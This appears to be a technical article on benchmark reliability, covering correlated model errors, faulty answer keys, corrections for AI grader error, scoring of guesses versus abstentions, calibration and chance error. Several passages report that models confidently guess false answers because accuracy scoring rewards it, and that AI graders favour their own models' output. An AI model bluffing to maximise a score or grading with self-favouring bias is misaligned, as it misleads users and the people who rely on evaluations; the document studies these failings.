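If 12 models made mistakes independently, they would almost never all make the same one. But their mistakes are correlated, because they learn from much of the same text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models judging false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then

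share that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models are each wrong on 10% of claims and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their mistakes raises this to 3.7%. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding more models. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as graders provide about as much information as two independent ones.

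In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. When each model's verdict was read from its internal activations, pairs from different families had less correlated mistakes than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

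Multiple-choice tests add another complication because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. When two of the three models studied were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. All three models disagreed with the key on 134 questions. Degtiarev and colleagues treat these keys only as candidates for human review, which seems right given how often the models make the same mistakes.

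EU law provides an example of how models come to share a mistake. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers had changed when officials corrected a published text. On three questions, all five models gave the uncorrected answer. In one of these, about plastics that touch food, they said that a certain test was not mandatory, as in the faulty text, but the corrected regulation requires it.

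If a test maker had copied the key for that question from the faulty text, all five models would have agreed with it. Comparing models' answers with the key cannot expose this kind of error, which causes wrong answers to be marked correct. In the formula for wrong keys, *c* would be close to 1. Correcting only the keys that models disagree with will therefore almost always raise scores, even where correcting every wrong key would lower some of them. Experts can estimate how many errors remain by also checking a random sample of the questions that nobody has disputed.

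Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a medical question-answering system draw eight answers to each question from the same model. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, all eight agreed at once on 746 questions, and the shared answer differed from the key on 100 of them (13.4%). The rate was 17.7% on the medical questions of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on the Indian entrance-exam questions of MedMCQA, and 79.0% on the expert-level MedXpertQA.

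Some of these answers must have been right but marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. But in *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) upheld objections to the keys for only 125 of 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, about 4%, so wrong keys probably explain only a minority of the cases.

Letting agents discuss a question before they answer makes their agreement less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-32B, consultation raised the share of medical questions with unanimous answers from 67.6% to 94.2%, and the share with unanimous wrong answers from 14.8% to 27.0%. Excluding 192 questions whose keys looked suspect did not change the direction of any result. So anyone using models to look for wrong keys should collect their answers separately.

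### Whether corrected keys change the ranking

Wrong keys spread evenly over a test shrink every gap between models' scores by the same proportion, so they should mostly preserve the models' ranking. This fits the results of Nananukul and Kejriwal, where removing the 125 faulty questions from their medical benchmarks raised scores by 2 to 3 points and barely changed the ranking.

Guo found somewhat larger changes on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Among the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label. Correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about 1 point, but some of the top ten models moved by up to two places in the ranking.

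Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest of the models compared after a revision dealt with 88 flawed questions in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. When the best models answer nearly every sound question correctly, most of the differences between their scores come from the flawed ones. A model can then fall behind by giving the right answer where the key is wrong, or by reading an ambiguous question differently from its author.

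Correcting answer keys matters most when comparing strong models with similar scores. It also matters whenever someone uses the score to estimate a model's error rate, since that estimate can be several times too high even if the model's rank is right.

### How automatic graders go wrong

A grader can misapply a correct key. Truong's article *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives the example of a grader that rejects "4.00" because the key lists "4". *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), the paper behind that article, notes that grading faults take more work to find than wrong keys, because reviewers have to read the models' responses as well as the questions.

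Haas and colleagues looked for responses that SimpleQA's automatic grader had trouble grading. They ran the grader ten times on each response, using a setting that made its output very random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most and found four patterns.

- Some responses were right but added information. Asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he stayed in office until 1950.
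- Some numbers were nearly right. The key says that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour.
- Some responses claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find.
- Others avoided the question, for example by saying that a television series never gives the exact number.

The grader was unsure whether to count the first two kinds of response as correct, and whether the last two were attempts at all.

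Haas and colleagues rewrote the grader's instructions and many of the numerical keys. The old instructions required a number to match the key to its last significant figure. The new keys include an acceptable range, usually about 1% either way for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. Small counts must still match exactly. For example, the key for the number of UN Volunteers in certain missions in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts 8,333.

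The grader must now also ignore anything that doesn't directly answer the question. A response that lists several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted, so listing guesses earns no credit. The instructions also include more examples of evasive replies.

Grading the same response ten times reveals only inconsistent grading. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, the grades agree and nobody checks the response. Using several graders can miss mistakes too, because different graders' mistakes are correlated. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three AI graders on about 1,000 short answers.

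| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 77 | 154 |
| DeepSeek | 86 | 73 | 159 |
| Qianwen | 44 | 125 | 169 |
| All three combined | 53 | 103 | 156 |

Combining the three graders produced no fewer mistakes than using GPT alone, and all three misgraded the same 89 answers. GPT misgraded about 15% of the answers, but it happened to accept as many wrong answers as it rejected correct ones, so the overall share it accepted was exactly right. These mistakes would not balance on a set with more correct answers, because GPT would have more chances to reject a correct answer and fewer to accept a wrong one.

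In knowledge tests, graders seem to err mostly by rejecting right answers. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) found this every time it compared the main grader with a second one. The two models used as second graders agreed on about 95% of the responses they both graded, so the choice between them made little difference for those responses.

### Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

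Two rates describe a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is *a*, then

observed score = *a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *a* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI graders:

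true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same correction works for wrong keys. In the earlier example, 6% wrong keys have the same effect as a grader with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 98%. Correcting the observed score of 92.16% gives (0.9216 − 0.02) / 0.92 = 0.98, the true score.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic rates for a grader. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a grader of factual answers had these rates, a reported score of 70% would imply a true accuracy of (0.70 − 0.032) / 0.839, or about 80%, and a reported 5% would imply only about 2%. The grader's two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy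 of about 20%, so it would underrate models above that level and overrate those below it.

A sensitivity estimated from 70 cases has a standard error of about 4 points, and this alone gives the corrected score of 80% a standard error of nearly 4 points. Grading more of the model's answers by machine would not reduce this error.

The correction can also fail completely. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, however low the grader's sensitivity is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader reported no defects in a batch of work by transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

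Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, uses human grades more directly. A grader marks all of a model's answers, and people also grade a random sample of them. The difference between the human and machine grades on the sample shows how far off the machine is. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a refined version called PPI++:

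estimate = human score on sample + λ × (machine score on all answers − machine score on sample)

The weight λ controls how much the machine's grades count. At 0, the estimate is simply the human score on the sample.

Suppose the machine accepts 70% of 4,000 answers. People grade a separate random sample of 200 and accept 78%, while the machine accepts 71% of the same 200. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 78 + (70 − 71), or 77%. It is one point below the human figure because the machine's grades show that the sample was slightly easier than the 4,000, which people could not have known from grading the sample alone.

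The benefit of prediction-powered inference is greater precision. With 200 human grades alone, the standard error is about 2.9 points. If the machine wrongly rejected 17 of those 200 answers and wrongly accepted 3, the method reduces the standard error to about 2.3 points with λ = 1, and to 2.0 with the best value of λ, about 0.65 here. Human graders alone would have to mark about 430 answers to match that 2.0.

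If the grader is nearly useless, the best λ is close to zero and the method relies almost entirely on the human grades. The Rogan-Gladen correction gets worse with such a grader because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero. Small errors in the estimated rates therefore become large errors in the result.

Both methods treat the human grades as the truth. If human graders use the same wrong answer key as the machine, their grades contain the same error, so the graders need to check the facts themselves. Human graders also disagree with one another, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that merging their conflicting grades can make AI graders seem to match or surpass human ones.

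### When a grader suits some models better than others

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can be measured once and used to correct every model's score only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates for all models. Those rates may differ because models write differently. For example, a grader may reject more right answers from a model that adds long explanations.

Suppose two models, one concise and one wordy, are both right 80% of the time. The grader's specificity is 95% for both, but its sensitivity is 95% for the concise model and 85% for the wordy one. It scores them at 77% and 69%, a gap of 8 points. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity of 90% gives 84.7% and 75.3%, which widens the gap to 9.4 points because the formula magnifies any difference that the shared rates don't explain. Using the grader's sensitivity for each model gives 80% for both.

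Fiedler found a severe case of this on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large's uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, which used human-labelled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

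These grades were unusually inaccurate. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A grader that compares short answers with a reliable key should do far better, but close comparisons can go wrong even with a better grader. The two models were practically tied on the mathematics questions. With the better of Fiedler's two graders, the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 points behind, and the confidence interval again excluded a tie. PPI++ put the difference at less than 1 point, with an interval that included zero.

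A model used as a grader may also favour its own responses. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. Most of the effects had weakened or disappeared, but models' preference for their own output when grading had grown stronger. A grader has less room to favour its own output when it checks responses against a short answer key than when it judges overall quality. Test makers can still take the precaution used in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, where no second grader marked responses from its own model family.

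The safest way to compare models is to have people grade a random sample of each model's answers. Grading 200 answers from each of 20 models would take 4,000 human grades, nearly as many as grading one model on all of SimpleQA. A test maker who cannot collect that many can still check a few dozen answers from each model, which would be enough to reveal large differences in the grader's errors from model to model.

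## Scoring answers, guesses and abstentions

After a grader marks every response, the test maker needs a rule for turning the marks into a score. The rule sets how many points a wrong answer gets compared with an admission of ignorance. Two agents with the same knowledge can therefore get very different scores if one guesses when unsure and the other abstains, and which one scores higher can depend on the rule.

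### The same answers under different rules

Suppose two agents each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. One guesses on the other 60 and gets 6 right. The other abstains on all 60, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. In the formulas below, *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the number of questions.

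| Measure | Formula | Agent that guesses | Agent that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 46% | 40% |
| Correct given attempted | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *a*) | 46% | 57% |
| Omniscience Index | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N* | −8 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*N* − *c*) | 100% | 0% |

The guessing agent has the higher accuracy, although it knows nothing that the other doesn't and gave 54 false answers. The agent that abstained does better on the other four measures.

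SimpleQA's F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, so it is low if either of them is low. An agent that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 gets 100% of its attempts right but has a low F1. The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is the headline measure of AA-Omniscience. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. AA-Omniscience also has a grade for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8. These count towards *N* but not *c* or *i*.

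Models with similar F1 scores can behave very differently. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues report almost the same F1 for Claude Opus 4 (28.3) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.2). Claude answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and left 64.5% unanswered. Gemini answered 27.8% correctly and 69.1% incorrectly, and left 3.1% unanswered. Gemini gave over four times as many wrong answers as Claude. Their net scores (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) would be about 3 for Claude and −41 for Gemini.

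### When a guess pays

Suppose an agent's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right, and abstaining scores 0. Under plain accuracy, answering scores *p* on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above 0. The Omniscience Index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than abstaining only if *p* is above one half.

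If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering pays when

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, or equivalently *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test maker sets *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The right penalty depends on how the agent will be used. If one wrong drug dose does as much harm as nine right ones do good, the agent should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

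Under F1, the threshold for answering depends on the agent's current score. Answering one more question adds 2*p* on average to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, because the question moves from *a* to *c* or *i*, which count double in the denominator. F1 therefore rises whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. Wei and colleagues warned that F1 rewards any answer with a better than even chance of being right, and they credit Adam Kalai of OpenAI with pointing out this flaw. An imperfect agent needs even less confidence. An agent with an F1 of 30% gains from answers that have only a 16% chance of being right, so the incentive to guess is strongest for the weakest agents.

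Penalizing wrong answers lets an agent score zero by refusing every question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero would have earned fourth place among 36 models when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025. No model came close to refusing everything, and the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third.

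### The argument that tests teach models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy scoring is partly to blame for hallucinations, which they define as plausible but false statements.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other text, so the model can only get it right by having seen it. Alan Turing found that the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, don't have this problem.

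Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, and the second step explains why it often doesn't. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while an abstention always scores zero under accuracy scoring. The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a reply with factual errors may get 5 or 6, while an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4. Developers choose training data, methods and final models partly by such scores, so they may select for guessing even if they never train on the tests.

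*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and the newer GPT-5-mini only 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8%, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, which suggests that o4-mini's original lead came entirely from its greater willingness to guess.

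The same paper tests a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The table gives the results as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
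| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scoring rule so that the agent knows the penalty for a mistake. Some school and university entrance exams have long announced penalties for wrong answers for the same reason. When the questions specified a penalty of 1, the check improved all four scores. It also helped slightly when they specified no penalty, but then the model used the check to choose the better answer instead of abstaining.

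Benchmarks do reward guessing, but that doesn't prove they caused models to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on this test, which is a counterexample to a strong version of the claim. Training on human ratings could also explain the guessing, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses, and this is consistent with both explanations.

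Experiments that change the training reward give more direct evidence that models learn to abstain when rewarded for it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives some credit for "I don't know". Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It remains unclear how much of today's guessing comes from public benchmarks, because benchmark scores influence models only through developers' choices.

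Open rubrics also face a practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues accept. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers, so an agent could handle stated penalties perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation.

### Why a hallucination rate can mislead

Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience v1.1 in late 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, 12%. The model declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% of questions. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

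About 13% of the answers the model gave were wrong (12 out of 91). The 57% rate is much higher because its denominator includes only the 21% of questions that the model did not answer correctly.

This denominator can make an agent look worse as it learns. Suppose an agent answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 35 of the questions it had declined. It gives the same 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/15, or 67%.

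The launch results contain a similar reversal. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly, and its net score of 4.8 implies that it got about 31% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 49%. Yet about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 46% for Opus, leaving out partly correct answers. Haiku had the lower hallucination rate because it declined to answer more often, which matters to someone who can look up the answer elsewhere.

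Opus scored 4.8, the best at launch, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates of 81% and 64% mean that they got about 49% and 39% of the questions wrong. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the original version with 33, according to Artificial Analysis. The revised questions in v1.1 cannot explain the rise to 67, because they lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus had, even though it gives well under half as many wrong answers.

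A low rate is just as hard to interpret, since an agent that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rates on v1.1 belong to two Gemini 4 models, at 4% each, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Accuracy and the hallucination rate together are enough to recover the net score:

net score = 100 × [accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)]

By this formula, a model with an 8% hallucination rate scores above zero only if it answers more than about 7% of the questions correctly.

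The term "hallucination rate" is also confusing because it has more than one definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the first Kalai paper, uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. On SimpleQA, that gives 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. AA-Omniscience uses wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which would give 99% and 33% for the same answers.

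When the hallucination rate is a separate component of a larger score, a correct answer can also lower that score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's composite index and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Take an agent with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. If the two parts are added, it earns 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it then correctly answers one of the nine questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 60%, and it earns 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points. The loss is tiny, but a correct answer should never lower a score. Another correct answer always raises the net score.

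The net score still subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting, one of the two models with a 4% hallucination rate, scores below Claude Fable 5.2. If, for illustration, it gets half the questions right, it gets 2% wrong and its net score is 48. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, it would still score 50 − 18 = 32, while Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to 79 − 108 = −29. Test makers can publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers so that readers can apply their own penalties.

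### Measuring calibration

A grade of right or wrong ignores how sure the agent was. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, compares the confidence given with each answer to the result:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Each answer adds to the sum the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is *p* and the agent states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest at *q* = *p* and gets worse if the agent overstates or understates its confidence.

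To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Confidences can have an ECE of zero without being useful. Suppose an agent gets 42 of 100 questions right and states 42% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidences don't help a user tell which answers to trust. Another agent states 90% confidence on 40 questions and gets 36 right, and states 10% on the other 60 and gets 6 right. It also has 42 right answers and an ECE of zero. The Brier score distinguishes the two agents, at 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

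ECE also depends on how answers are binned. If half the answers in a bin have 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time, the bin shows no error. Putting the two halves in separate bins reveals a gap of 10 points in each.

Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because chance produces gaps when a bin holds few answers. With 300 answers spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin has 20. If a perfectly calibrated agent is right about 70% of the time in a bin, the average gap there due to chance is about 8 points. ECE counts every gap as positive, so they do not cancel out, and small tests make agents look worse calibrated than they are. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width for stated confidence, but 30 bins with equal numbers of answers for the frequency of repeated answers. ECEs calculated from these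 two sets of bins would not be directly comparable.

Errors in the answer key bias both measures. When a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence and the key is wrong, the model looks severely overconfident. This matters for Humanity's Last Exam, where most models had calibration errors above 70% and experts have disputed many of the official answers. The models were probably still very overconfident, since the disputed answers affect too few questions to explain such large errors.

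The way testers ask for confidence changes which questions are in the sample. In the SimpleQA experiment, the prompt required a best guess and a percentage in the same reply, so every question should have produced an answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a second prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. For two of the models, another model also judged whether the first reply was an answer, an abstention or a claim that the information given was not enough to answer the question. If testers leave out abstentions, the result covers only the questions the agent chose to answer, which are probably the easier ones.

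A model can also be well calibrated and still hallucinate constantly. Kalai and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but a user who ignores the confidence gets only false answers. They had earlier proposed testing behaviour instead, by telling the agent to answer only when its confidence is above a stated level and checking whether its answers are right at least that often.

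### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

The *Nature* paper applied this kind of test to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At 50%, all four scored above zero, from 0.14 points per question for Claude to 0.46 for Gemini.

At 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to refuse every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three quarters of the agent's answers were right. A calibrated agent would have been right more often than that, because it would have been well over 75% sure of many of its answers. Faulty questions explain only part of the shortfall. If 3% of SimpleQA's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent would still score 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 at the highest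 penalty.

These results show that open rubrics can achieve only a limited amount on their own. The models were told the penalty for a mistake and still made too many, so the incentive to guess cannot have been their only problem.

Checking the models' answers for consistency helped identify errors, but the models did not do this by default. Without the check, GPT-5 was right on about 53% of the questions it attempted. The check withheld 37 answers per 100 questions, about 30 of which were wrong, and raised accuracy on the remaining attempts to 75%.

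GPT-5-mini's abstentions also suggest partial self-knowledge. It declined about 63% of the SimpleQA questions under the ordinary instructions and less than 2% when told to guess, which raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. Assuming that its success on the other questions stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave under the ordinary instructions. It was therefore fairly good at recognising questions it could not answer, but it still got more than half of the questions it chose to answer wrong.

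Some newer models withhold wrong answers far more reliably. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% means it gave a wrong answer to at most 4% of the questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1. The rate does not measure how many right answers it also withheld. Testers could find out by asking the declined questions again with an instruction to guess, as the *Nature* experiment did with GPT-5-mini. If very few of the guesses were correct, the model would have been declining questions it could not answer.

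## Chance error in a benchmark score

Even with sound questions and a perfect grader, a score depends partly on luck, both in which questions are asked and in which answers the agent gives. Leading models often score within a point or two of one another, so it matters how large a gap luck alone can produce.

### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average result is *p*. A right answer is 1 − *p* above that average and a wrong one is *p* below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

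*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers to *n* questions has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a proportion divides its variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. An agent that scores 80% on it has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.3 points. About 95% of chance errors are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, so the 95% confidence interval is 74.4% to 85.6% with 198 questions and 77.5% to 82.5% with 1,000.

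These calculations are routine in other sciences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged AI developers to adopt them and to publish the standard error and number of questions next to every score.

The formula is unreliable on very small tests. If an agent gets 50 out of 50 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score about 8% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are often far too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommend other methods for those tests.

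Miller splits the variance into a part due to the choice of questions, which differ in difficulty, and a part due to the agent's inconsistency on any one question. If an agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, the variance of a single graded answer is 0.5 × 0.5, or 1/4. Differences in difficulty account for 1/12 of this and inconsistency for 1/6.

Asking each question *K* times and averaging the grades divides only the second part of the variance by *K*. In this example, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

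Setting the temperature to zero also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it. On a true/false test, the agent in the example would then always give the answer it had favoured. The total variance would still be 1/4, but all of it would come from the choice of questions, so repeating the questions could not reduce it. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang (2025) also found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the total error was similar at low and high temperatures, but that at the low temperature most of it came from the choice of questions.

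### Comparing two agents on the same questions

Suppose agent A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and agent B gets 770. If each had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.8 points. The 3-point lead would be only 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

Agents usually answer the same questions, however, and tend to find the same ones hard. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Let *b* be the share of questions that only A gets right and *c* the share that only B gets right. The difference is 1 on the first group, −1 on the second and 0 everywhere else, which gives

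standard error of the difference = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*)

If A alone is right on 95 questions and B alone on 65, the standard error is √((0.16 − 0.0009) / 1,000), or 1.3 points. The lead is now 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points. The agents' scores have not changed, but the comparison is more precise because the 840 questions on which they agree no longer add noise.

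The gain from pairing depends on how often the agents disagree. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. This rule of thumb lets a reader judge a published gap without the question-by-question results. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 5% level, but only by about 8 points for a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The reduction is this large because, in paired comparisons, inconsistent answers to the same problem usually cause more error than the choice of problems.

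Miller uses two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how ignoring chance error can mislead. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, while Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on HumanEval and on MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, because MATH has 5,000 questions and the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points. A reader who only counted wins would think Dreadnought was better.

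A test maker can use the same formula to decide how many questions to write. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% level, a test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired differences / *d*²

Miller assumes a variance of 1/9 in an example where detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is based on this example, which leaves out inconsistent answers. With the variance of 0.16 from the comparison of A and B, the number rises to about 1,400. Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions. GPT-5 and o3 differ by 0.4 points on SimpleQA Verified. If both have a true accuracy near 50% and follow Wang's rule, detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 120,000 questions.

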